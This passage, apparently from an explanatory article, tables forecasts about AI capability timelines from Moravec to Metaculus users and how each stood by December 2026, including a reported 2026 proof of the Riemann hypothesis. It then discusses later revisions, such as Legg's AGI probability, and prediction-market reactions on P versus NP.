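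| Forecaster | Made | What exactly they forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | $1,000 computer with the brain's speed by 2030 | Reached around 2020, on his estimate of the brain |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Not due; his hardware date was too early |
| Legg | 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Not due |
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | AI equal to the best Putnam entrants around 2050 | Almost certainly met, about 25 years early |
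| Amodei | October 2024 | AI above Nobel level in most fields could come as early as 2026 | Met in mathematics only; "could" leaves nothing to refute |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | 50% chance by 2042 of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | Not due |
| Schwartz, against Litt | December 2024 | Riemann hypothesis proved by the end of 2026 | Schwartz won |
| Brundage, against Marcus | Around the end of 2024 | AI does eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Not due |
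| Anthropic | March 2025 | Expects AI at Nobel level in most disciplines in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not shown outside mathematics; a few months left |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AI takes over AI research, most likely in 2027 | Not due; postponed in 2025, restored in 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2025 | 60% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
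| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI about a decade away | Not due |
| Marcus | November 2025 | No AGI in 2027, and probably none this decade | Not due |
| Tao | October 2026 | Riemann hypothesis perhaps in 2050 | Proved about 24 years early |
| Metaculus users | November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis in 2035 | Proved about nine years early |

Recent forecasts of when AI would complete set tasks in mathematics have mostly been too late, whereas Simon predicted success too early. Most forecasts about broad ability are not yet due, so the mathematical results don't prove that the early dates for AGI are right. Someone who underestimated AI in mathematics might still be right about biology.

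### Forecasts revised since 20 November

Legg said in September that he was still comfortable with 50% for minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that he raised it to 65% after the Riemann proof and the other results of late November. A modest increase seems right, because minimal AGI means doing what most people can do. Most people can't do research mathematics, so a famous proof is weak evidence about the everyday abilities that are still missing.

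Bettors reacted much more strongly. Within a week, the implied chance on one prediction market that someone would settle whether P equals NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. The market also implied a 16% chance of a verified answer by the end of 2026, so the first of these forecasts can be checked within weeks.
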